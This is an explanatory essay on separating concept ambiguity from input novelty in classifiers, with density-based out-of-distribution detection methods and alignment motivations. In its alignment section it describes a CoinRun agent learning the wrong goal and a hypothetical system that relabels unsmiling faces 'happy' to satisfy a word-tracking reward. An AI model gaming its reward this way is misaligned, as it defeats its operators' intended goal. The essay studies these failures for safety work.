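# Telling concept ambiguity apart from novelty: disagreement among hypotheses and low input density

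## Two reasons to distrust a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph, after training on examples that people have labelled. Even classifiers that label every training example correctly make mistakes on new inputs, and two causes of those mistakes are easy to confuse. One is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. The other is concept ambiguity, where the input consists of familiar things, but several rules that fit the training labels equally well give different answers on it.

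An input can be both novel and ambiguous, and either is a reason to distrust the prediction. Novelty can be detected from the inputs alone, by checking whether the new one resembles the old ones, but detecting concept ambiguity requires comparing rules that fit the training data. The remedies also differ, since a label that shows which rule is correct may not help the model handle images from an unfamiliar camera.

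### Lions in the desert, huskies in the snow

A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns an answer h(x), or a probability for each answer, to every possible input x. Training searches a large collection of hypotheses, H, for one whose answers match the labels. The inputs come from a source, such as a hospital archive or a camera in a particular place, and the training distribution, p(x), describes how often that source produces each kind of input.

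Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, describe a small test problem that the start-up Aligned AI was working on. In a version with numbers added, the training set has 500 photographs of lions in deserts, labelled 1, and 500 of huskies in snow, labelled 0. Rule A answers 1 when the animal is a lion, and Rule B answers 1 when the background is a desert. Both rules label all 1,000 photographs correctly.

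A person who sorted the pictures knows which rule they had in mind, but the data contain only pictures and digits. More data of the same kind would not help, because both rules would still have zero errors after a million more pictures of lions in deserts and huskies in snow.

Real classifiers sometimes end up with rule B, though nobody would choose it on purpose. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, mention a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it found patients who were already being treated. In an old and probably invented story, an army network meant to detect tanks learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, deliberately reproduced this failure by fine-tuning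 an existing image model on pictures of tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light. The model separated a sample of its training pictures perfectly, but it failed to separate tanks from empty forests in similar pictures where brightness was less closely tied to tanks, because it had learned to use brightness.

Now take three new photographs.

An ordinary photograph of a lion in a desert looks like 500 of the training pictures, and both rules output 1, so neither reason to distrust the prediction applies.

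For a husky in a desert, however, rule A predicts 0 and rule B predicts 1. One of them is wrong, and we can't tell which from the 1,000 labels. Yet the picture isn't unusual, since the training set has many pictures of huskies and many of sand.

The last photograph again shows a lion in a desert, but it was taken with an infrared camera. Suppose the outline of the animal and the shape of the dunes are still visible, so both rules still work and both output 1. The pixel values, however, are unlike those of any ordinary-camera photograph in the training set.

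| New photograph | Rule A | Rule B | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | 1 | 1 | none |
| Husky in desert | 0 | 1 | the rules disagree |
| Lion in desert, infrared | 1 | 1 | the input is novel |

Whether the husky in the desert is also novel depends on how we describe pictures. The training set contains no husky in a desert, so the picture is novel if we record animal and background as a pair. If we record them separately, both are common.

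### The two signals, defined

A representation is the set of features or coordinates in which inputs are described and compared. It might be raw pixels, a list of objects in the scene, or the numbers inside a neural network. Write φ(x) for input x in the chosen representation. Density is a measure of how thickly the training inputs cluster around a point in that representation. The novelty signal fires when

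p(φ(x)) < τ

where τ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. An input with high density under some stated collection of inputs is familiar with respect to that collection.

The choice of φ matters a good deal because a network's features may not match a person's sense of similarity. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a systematic mismatch of this sort across many vision models, and showed one model's internal map with animals, food and furniture jumbled together. An input can be in a dense region of such a map and still seem very odd to a person.

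The disagreement signal needs one more definition. The well-fitting set contains every hypothesis under consideration whose error on the labelled training data is as low as the best, within a tolerance δ:

err(h) ≤ lowest error in H + δ

With δ = 0, rules A and B both belong to it. The signal fires on x when the well-fitting set contains two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ with

h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)

For hypotheses that output probabilities, exact inequality is too sensitive a test of disagreement, because two sensible models will almost always differ in the third decimal place. The usual fix is to require a gap larger than some ε. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates disagreement with four points marked plus and four marked minus. Four different boundaries all separate these points correctly, but a new point lands on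 the plus side of some boundaries and the minus side of others. In the talk's scheme, called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the learner declines to answer in such a case, sees the true label, and drops the models that did badly. If H is a small finite set or a simple linear family, the learner can succeed with high probability without declining too often. The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in H, which MIRI concedes is unrealistic.

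The words "under consideration" are essential to the definition. Suppose H contained every possible rule. Then it would contain the rule "do what rule A does, except on this one new photograph, where the answer is reversed", which also fits all 1,000 training pictures. One could write such a rule for any new photograph, so the disagreement signal would fire on everything, including the ordinary lion in the ordinary desert. Stuart Armstrong, the Aligned AI researcher behind much of the work on concept ambiguity, discusses a version of this difficulty in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Armstrong's answer is to ignore rules that flip for no reason, unless something in the evidence hints at a flip. That seems right, but it is a judgement about which rules are reasonable, and someone has to build it into H.

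A set that is too small fails in the opposite way. With only rule A in H, the husky in the desert produces no disagreement. The infrared lion is also less safe than the table suggests, because the table compares only A and B. A third rule, "answer 1 if the animal is tawny", would fit the training pictures equally well, but an infrared picture has no tawny in it, so the rule would answer 0.

It is hard to say how many rules belong in the set, even for very simple pictures. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of an image of one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero", and a pair of ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A classifier could use the upper left curve of the top zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments, and do equally well. According to Armstrong, unlabelled pictures narrow this down by showing which features can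 appear without the others, and some methods for building a varied set of hypotheses depend on that.

The two signals use different information. Erasing all 1,000 labels would not change the density of any photograph, but it would leave no way to tell which hypotheses fit well. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an exact result for density in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input came from a distribution other than the training distribution. The best possible score for that task is a ratio of two input densities, one for each distribution, and does not involve labels. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) also separates questions about inputs from questions about labels, noting that human annotators can disagree sharply about an image that comes straight from the training distribution. The parallel is loose, because the ambiguity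 in that paper comes from imprecise labelling, whereas the lion and husky labels are all precise.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related argument. As training data accumulate, uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct shrinks, but strange inputs still exist, so a measure of that uncertainty cannot be a general detector of strange inputs. The conclusion holds, but the premise is not fully general. The uncertainty shrinks only where the data can distinguish the hypotheses, so it would never shrink between rules A and B.

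Vocabulary adds to the confusion. Farquhar and Gal argue in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously and may mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. They separate four kinds of out-of-distribution data. "Novelty" more narrowly means low density in a stated representation, and anyone who reports it should be able to name that representation.

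### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Operators usually cannot write down what they intend, so they give examples, which can be interpreted in more than one way. The MIRI talk gives the example of a cat detector whose training set contains only house cats and dogs. The labels may not determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. The talk proposes that the classifier should report the case as ambiguous and let a person decide.

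Misreading a photograph does little damage, but learning the wrong goal from examples does more. Franklin and colleagues cite CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fit the training levels equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agents played as skillfully as before but tended to ignore the coin and head for the right-hand end.

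A capable system can also create the ambiguous case itself. In Armstrong's toy example from the AXRP interview, every training picture shows either a smiling person with the word "happy" written across it or an unsmiling person with the word "sad". If the system later gains the ability to edit the words, it can label unsmiling faces "happy", and a reward that tracked the word would count these as successes.

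Alignment researchers have not always distinguished the two conditions. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) names "inductive ambiguity identification" as the first of its eight research topics, meaning the problem of getting a system to notice, and tell its operators, when the training data leave the classification of a new case badly under-determined. The paper compares this with another research agenda's "robustness to distributional change", which includes detecting novelty and responding conservatively, and concludes that the underlying technical challenge is the same.

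The lions and huskies suggest that this was too quick. If a person labels the husky in the desert 0, rule B is wrong on a labelled example and drops out, which removes the doubt about every later husky in a desert or lion in snow. If the person labels the infrared lion 1 instead, both rules survive because both predicted 1, and the next husky in a desert is as ambiguous as before. The infrared label still has some value as a check that the rules work with the new camera. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a learner that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks for labels that will rule some of them out. This addresses disagreement among the hypotheses and doesn't use a density estimate.

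A system that asks a person about every novel or ambiguous input does not need to tell the two apart. The distinction matters when the system has to limit its questions, or when somebody has to fix the underlying fault.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the wider problem model splintering, which happens when features or concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. Franklin and colleagues give the example of the old definition of death as the stopping of the heart. That definition worked for most of history because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all came together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police system that still relied on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

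Concept extrapolation responds to this by extending a concept across the break while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a continuum of cases, from whether a repainted car is still a car to a change in one's basic picture of reality. The car question has one obvious answer, but it may be quite unclear what to do when one's basic picture of reality changes.

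In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments where the model holds, and a probability distribution relating the features. A better model may have more features or cover more environments. A goal defined on the old features then has to be extended to the new ones, and it splinters if two natural ways of extending it disagree. (Armstrong admits that he has not formalised words like "natural" and "simply".) In the lion and husky example, the old environment contains only two kinds of picture, the new one contains all four combinations of animal and background, and rules A and B are the two natural ways of extending the labels.

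Thomas and Eli summarise the resulting plan as keeping all the extrapolations that are consistent with training, then picking a safe one. They doubt that this is enough, because having the correct extrapolation of a human goal does not by itself give anyone a way to train a deep learning system to pursue it.

Armstrong had also linked splintering to out-of-distribution behaviour, but a commenter on the original post thought the link weak. The commenter imagined a classifier that trains on black cats and white dogs, learns to sort them by colour, and is then shown white cats and black dogs. These inputs are outside its training distribution, but its features and probability distribution are the same as before, so no model has changed. On this view, a classifier leaves its distribution when its inputs change, while splintering happens when a learning system revises its own model. The commenter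 also allowed for a looser usage in which either event can cause splintering. When Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, the commenter replied that you prevent the first problem by watching or improving the environment and the second by changing the learning system. They agreed that the options may be much the same once either problem has occurred.

The commenter is right that these are different events, but the example is also a case of concept ambiguity. "Sort by animal" and "sort by colour" both fit the training pictures but classify a white cat differently, even if the classifier's model isn't revised. So concept ambiguity can occur without splintering in the commenter's strict sense, and one can test for it with the training data and a fixed set of hypotheses.

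### What a practitioner has to decide

To know when to trust the lion and husky classifier, its user first has to choose a representation and a density threshold, and decide which hypotheses to compare. They should then compute both signals on the same photographs and compare the results, because one signal alone would miss either the infrared lion or the husky in the desert.

When a warning fires, the next step is to find the cause. A run of infrared pictures may mean only that a different camera is now supplying the inputs, which is a change in p(x). The correct label for a given picture may also have changed, which neither signal measures directly. The cause helps determine whether to trust the answer anyway, ask for a label, or hand the decision to a person. If the aim is to choose between A and B, a label for the husky in the desert would be useful, but one for the infrared lion would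 help little.

The detectors also need testing on pictures whose problem is already known. If the disagreement detector flags every infrared photograph, even those on which all the reasonable rules agree, it is probably responding to the camera.

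## Measuring how unlike the training data an input is

The novelty signal fires when an input's density falls below a threshold. A training set is only a list of points, so the user has to estimate the density or find a substitute for it. Usually, the user starts with a reference collection, such as the 1,000 photographs of lions and huskies, and a set of features that describe each item. A program then fits a score that rises as inputs become less like the collection. The user computes this score on familiar inputs that weren't used in the fitting and picks a threshold from the results.

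To tell whether an input resembles what the classifier learned from, a user has to use the classifier's own training data as the reference collection. Adding 200 infrared photographs to that collection would make the infrared lion familiar, even if the classifier had never trained on an infrared picture. Many methods use the numbers in the network's penultimate layer, the one just before its output, as features.

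### Four ways to compute a score

Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on every training input and adds the bumps up. Write z for the features φ(x) of a new input, and z₁ to zₙ for those of the n training inputs. With d features, the estimate is

p̂(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h) / hᵈ

where K is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The novelty score is −log p̂(z). If h is too small, almost every new photograph falls in a gap between bumps, and if it is too large, the bumps merge and hide the real gaps.

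*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors on agents that learn by trial and error, lists a badly chosen bandwidth and a large number of features as weaknesses of the method. With many features, the data are too sparse. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals makes ten billion cells, and 1,000 photographs can occupy at most 1,000 of them. A network's penultimate layer often has hundreds of features.

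Mahalanobis distance copes with more features by assuming a shape for the data. It treats each class c as an ellipsoidal cloud with its own centre μ_c. All the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. In the version that *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes, novelty depends on the squared distance to the nearest centre:

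M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ gives the same gap more weight in a feature that varies little than in one that varies widely. If the clouds are Gaussian, M(x) equals minus twice the log density of the nearest cloud, plus a constant. But they may well not be, since learned features failed a standard test of normality in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022).

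Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance from the new input to its kth nearest training input:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If even the fiftieth-nearest training picture is far away, few are nearby. Sun and colleagues found that the rescaling matters a good deal, and that plain distances between a standard classifier's features did not perform well.

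The remaining approach uses a generative model, which learns to produce new inputs like its training data. Some kinds also give a density for any input. An autoregressive model multiplies together the probability of each pixel given the pixels before it. A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns pictures into draws from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a Gaussian, so that

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

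The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The score is −log p(x), often called the negative log-likelihood. The model can work directly on pixels, so it doesn't require a classifier.

### A threshold, worked through

Suppose the user scores each photograph from 0 to 1 on warmth, meaning how far reds outweigh blues, and on brightness. The lion photographs centre on (0.8, 0.5) and the husky photographs on (0.2, 0.8). In both groups, warmth and brightness are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a group's centre is then the squared difference in warmth divided by 0.01, plus the squared difference in brightness divided by 0.04. An infrared picture comes out grey, so its warmth is 0.5.

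| Photograph | Warmth | Brightness | Squared distance to lion centre | Squared distance to husky centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 25.25 | 2 |
| Lion in desert, infrared | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13 | 9.25 | 9.25 |

Before fitting, the user set aside 100 of the 1,000 photographs, 50 of each kind. The 95th-lowest of their scores is 6.1, close to the theoretical value of 5.99 for perfectly Gaussian clouds. With the threshold at 6.1, the detector accepts 95% of the held-out photographs. It also accepts the ordinary lion and flags the infrared one. Scores from the fitting set are less suitable for choosing the threshold because they tend to be too low. In the nearest-neighbour method, for instance, each fitting photograph is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

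If the user had recorded only brightness, the infrared lion would be half a standard deviation from the husky centre, so it would seem ordinary.

This detector flags about one familiar photograph in twenty. On a day with 1,000 familiar photographs and ten infrared ones like this, it will raise about 60 warnings, about 50 of them false. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more strange pictures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the choice of threshold an inherent problem in this kind of outlier detection. The 95% convention doesn't solve it, because it fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown.

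Sun and colleagues measured how often detectors missed foreign pictures, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures, then fed in pictures from five other datasets. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 38% of the foreign pictures on average and the nearest-neighbour detector 29%, but Mahalanobis did better on three of the five datasets. It accepted 9% of a set of house numbers, against 28% for nearest neighbours, and 84% of a set of photographs of places, against 48%.

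Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that some unevenness of this kind is unavoidable. Any score computed on one input at a time does no better than guessing against some foreign sources. The score reduces each picture to a single number, so it cannot detect a source whose pictures produce the same spread of numbers as familiar ones. In the worked example, a faulty camera that delivered only the brighter half of the lion photographs would produce about the same distances from the centre as a working one. Anyone choosing a score therefore has to say which kinds of foreign input matter.

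### Foreign pictures with higher likelihood

A generative model can give a higher likelihood to pictures unlike its training data than to new pictures from the dataset it was trained on. Many researchers had expected these models to be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because they model the density of whole pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood it gave to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture in favour of the house numbers.

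A detector that flagged low likelihood would thus accept house numbers more readily than the animals and vehicles in its training data. The same happened when the model was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other families of generative model. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

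Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. The pixel values in the two datasets have similar averages, but those of the house numbers vary less. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 shows how lower variance can raise likelihood. Its log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The average log density is therefore −0.5 plus the constant for the Gaussian's own samples, but −0.125 plus the constant, which is higher, for data with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The researchers derived a similar result for a simplified Glow and found that making pictures greyer, which reduces the variance of their pixels, raised their likelihood.

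This explains which foreign datasets get high likelihoods, but not much about what the models have learned. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) studied flows in which each layer predicts some of a picture's pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on pictures of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits very well. Flows could separate two datasets when the researchers explicitly trained them to, so lack of capacity did not cause the failure. Detection improved when the researchers restricted the networks that make the predictions, or trained the flow on high-level features instead of pixels.

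Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error, and their arithmetic shows that a small error is enough. Suppose there are a million possible familiar pictures, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur. If a model wrongly moves slightly more than 1% of its probability onto the foreign pictures, it will rate each of them likelier than any familiar one, which makes it useless as a detector. It will still be an excellent generator, producing familiar pictures almost 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on familiar data will fall only from −13.816 to about −13.826. The argument assumes that the source of CIFAR-10 would never yield a house number, which Zhang and colleagues admit nobody can test, though it seems reasonable.

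The explanations of Kirichenko and Zhang are compatible, since a bias toward smooth local patterns could plausibly cause the error. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds that many different density models can fit the same training data, so the likelihood from any one of them is unreliable on inputs unlike that data. It proposes using several models, but this can't help much when they all share a bias. Nalisnick and colleagues got nearly identical results when they averaged five separately trained Glow models.

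### High density and typicality

Even a perfect density model can give its highest density to an input that practically never occurs. One example is a Gaussian in d dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. Its density peaks at the mean, but samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. For d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, that distance is about 55, and almost all samples are within three units of that distance. The density at the mean is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, but the region around the mean has so little volume that samples practically never land there. If the mean is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density even though the images drawn from the distribution look like noise.

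The typical set consists of the inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average for the distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging whatever falls outside it, including inputs with suspiciously high likelihood. For a batch of M inputs, their test fires when

|(1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ| > ε

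where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training data. They set ε by drawing many batches from held-out familiar data and finding how far those stray from Ĥ. The test assumes that foreign batches have a different average likelihood from familiar ones.

That assumption held for house numbers. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It failed on CIFAR-100, a closely related dataset, where it flagged only about a fifth of batches even with 150 pictures in each. For some other pairs of datasets, the likelihoods overlapped almost completely. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that, in most applications, inputs don't arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely foreign. The test is also little help to a user who has to decide about a single picture, such as one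 husky.

Zhang and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary between familiar and foreign inputs. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of these with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify calling all heads foreign. Zhang and colleagues think that when typicality tests work, it is because they happen to correct for the models' errors.

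Likelihood ratios are another reply to the same failure. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied DNA sequences from bacteria. Their model's likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which says little about whether the species is new. Likelihood alone reached an AUROC of 0.626. AUROC is the chance that a random foreign input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. They then trained a second model on copies of the data with randomly changed letters and used the ratio

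LLR(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

where p₀ is the second model and a low ratio counts as novel. The random changes destroy meaningful patterns but leave crude statistics such as the share of G and C mostly intact, so those statistics should cancel out.

The method assumes that an input splits into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models capture the background equally well. The background is whatever survives the random changes, which may differ from the visual background of a photograph, such as sand or snow. The ratio may also cancel features needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared both scores on a model trained on clothing pictures. The ratio raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.165 to 0.864, but lowered it for house numbers from 0.998 to 0.546.

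### Detection in 2025 and 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that raw likelihood also failed badly with a diffusion transformer, a more recent kind of image generator. It also reports that a density model of network features became a better detector when it was made to fit the data worse.

Distances between features have done better, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) says they have regained prominence. Much of the recent work adjusts the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ rescales feature vectors to length 1 before fitting. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this is meant to bring them closer to the Gaussian shape the method assumes. *MahaVar* also uses the distances to all the class centres, not just the nearest. A familiar input tends to be much closer to one centre than to the rest, so the variance of these distances helps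 show whether an input is familiar. The variance is more useful with a hundred classes than with only lions and huskies.

Nearest-neighbour methods remain the main alternative. *ReMaD* (2026) does not use them because comparing each new input with stored examples can require a lot of computation on large datasets. Sun and colleagues had argued that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of pictures, so the objection depends on the hardware and on whether the user can keep the training features. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) checks whether the features fall inside boxes fitted to the training data instead of measuring distances.

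For language models, the first difficulty is establishing a reference collection to compare inputs against, because few outsiders know what a commercial model was trained on. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also notes that web-scale training data are so broad that the boundary between familiar and foreign text has become blurry. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that the internal features of closed models are inaccessible. Without those features, outsiders cannot compute distances in the model's own representation.

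Some researchers try to detect whether a given text was in the training data. The common approach treats high likelihood as a sign that it was, but *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) shows that this can mistake predictable new text for training text, and corrects for the text's predictability. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses the model's gradients, the adjustments that training on the text would make. Both methods need more access to the model than many commercial services give. Whether a text was in the training data is also a different question from how much similar text was there. The data may include a very strange poem but not a particular routine business letter, even if it has millions of similar letters.

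A more practical approach is to use a collection that the user does have. A hospital could take 10,000 past questions to its chatbot, convert them into feature vectors with an open model, fit a nearest-neighbour score, and set a threshold using held-out questions. A warning would then mean that a question is unlike those the hospital usually gets, though the chatbot may have trained on similar ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that further training on familiar examples can improve detection where users can train the model themselves.

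### Novelty scores and answers

None of these formulas uses a hypothesis's output, h(x). Labels do affect the Mahalanobis score, because they determine which training pictures share a centre, and they shape the features of any network trained on them. But the nearest centre is not a prediction. In the worked example, the infrared lion is closer to the husky centre, although rules A and B both output 1.

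Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe low density as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is correct. This reasoning holds for very flexible hypothesis spaces, because almost any boundary between the classes is possible where there are no training examples, so hypotheses that fit the data well can disagree there. The proxy can fail when the set of hypotheses is small. For example, rules A and B agree on the infrared lion whether its score is 9 or 900.

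## New combinations of familiar features

Suppose the warmth-and-brightness detector from the worked example receives a picture of the husky in the desert. Sand fills most of the frame, so the picture might have a warmth of 0.7 and a brightness of 0.6. Its squared distance from the lion centre is then 1.25, far below the threshold of 6.1, so the detector accepts it as ordinary. The picture would count as new if the 1,000 photographs were catalogued by animal and background together, because none of them shows a husky in a desert.

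### Counting features or counting combinations

The table gives the frequencies in the catalogue for single features and for pairs.

| Photograph | Frequency of animal | Frequency of background | Product of the two | Frequency of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Husky in snow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Husky in desert | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Lion in snow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

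A detector that multiplies single-feature frequencies gives all four kinds of picture the same score, so it cannot flag the husky in the desert without flagging the other three kinds too. Counting pairs of features instead does flag it. The pairs matter for this classifier because rules A and B disagree on both missing pairs and on no others.

Counting combinations becomes impractical as the number of features grows, though, because 1,000 photographs are too few to cover every combination. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test samples whose objects had never all appeared together in the training data of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. This was true of 17% to 44% of captions and 89% to 98% of pictures. The share was higher for pictures because they contain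 many background objects that captions leave out. A detector that flagged every new combination of objects would therefore flag nearly every ordinary photograph.

One compromise is to compare a pair's frequency with the frequency that its parts would predict. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, use pointwise mutual information:

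PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is log 2 for lion and desert and minus infinity for husky and desert. A pair of rare things that usually appear together scores high, so the measure separates odd pairings from rare parts. (It compares two features of an input. The mutual information that serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty compares answers with hypotheses.)

Most novelty detectors don't make this comparison. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of objects with a normal part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. Of the 13 existing detectors with a reported score on these pictures, 11 had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than guessing. A detector that checks how the parts fit together reached 0.94. On real photographs of object classes that share parts but arrange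 them differently, it reached only 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the best of the other detectors.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, split a picture into regions, label each region with a known class, and check whether that mix of labels occurred in training. In a dataset very different from the training data, about 68% of the pictures had a mix that never occurred in training. This often happens because the model has no label for an unfamiliar object and gives its parts several wrong ones, so an unseen mix doesn't always mean that familiar objects appear in a new combination. If the only known classes were lions and huskies, the method would probably label the sand "lion". It might then be right to flag our picture, but it would do so because it mistook the sand for a lion next to the husky.

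### The same inputs in different coordinates

Continuous features bring a further difficulty, since density can change when someone merely rewrites the numbers. Let x be a feature with density p_X, and let y = g(x), where g is smooth and invertible. A short interval of width dx around x becomes an interval of width dy = |g′(x)| dx around y. The same inputs fall in both, so the probabilities are equal: p_Y(y) dy = p_X(x) dx. Hence

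p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |g′(x)|

With several features, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces g′(x), as in the formula for normalizing flows.

Suppose x is the brightness of a photograph, spread uniformly over (0, 1), and a second program stores y = x² instead. Every brightness has density 1 in x, but its density in y is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The change of variable alone gives two photographs that were equally dense a density ratio of 9 to 1.

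The change affects which inputs a detector flags. Suppose the detector flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density. If the program stores x², it flags the brightest pictures, those with x above 0.95. If the program stores √x, the density is 2√x and the detector flags the darkest pictures, those with x below 0.05. The false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases, but no picture is flagged in both.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue more generally, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result under any invertible recoding of the inputs, because such a recoding loses no information. We would expect the same of a perfect classifier. Density thresholds fail this requirement. For practically any ranking of the inputs, Le Lan and Dinh construct a recoding whose densities follow that ranking, by stretching one coordinate where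 they want low density and squeezing it where they want high density. One recoding makes the density equal everywhere, so the typicality test cannot separate the inputs either. With two or more features, they can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the features follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which inputs are anomalous.

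None of this depends on estimation error, which Zhang and colleagues blamed for the failures of generative models. The densities here are perfect.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that leaves the coding unchanged. They generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels occupy a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white ones do, so black and white have the same density. Only the dark grey falls below the threshold, although the white pixels also stand out to a person.

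One objection to this principle is that it tells users to ignore good reasons they may have for measuring brightness rather than its square. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design features to mislead a detector, but they note that cameras, compression and downsampling all recode pictures, usually for purposes unrelated to novelty. Users who have reasons for preferring one coding should state them, because those reasons partly determine what the detector treats as novel.

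### Fixing a reference

A density is probability per unit of volume, and recoding changes the unit. One solution is to fix a reference measure, such as volume in raw brightness, and use it whatever the program stores. Another is to divide p by a second density q, which describes some reference source of inputs. Recoding x as y = g(x) divides both p and q by |g′(x)|, so their ratio does not change. Suppose q(x) = 2x, so that bright pictures are more common in the reference source. In x, the ratio p/q is 1/0.2 = 5 at x = 0.1 and 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 at x = 0.9. In y, p is 5 and 0.56 at those points and q is 1 at both, so the ratios are the same.

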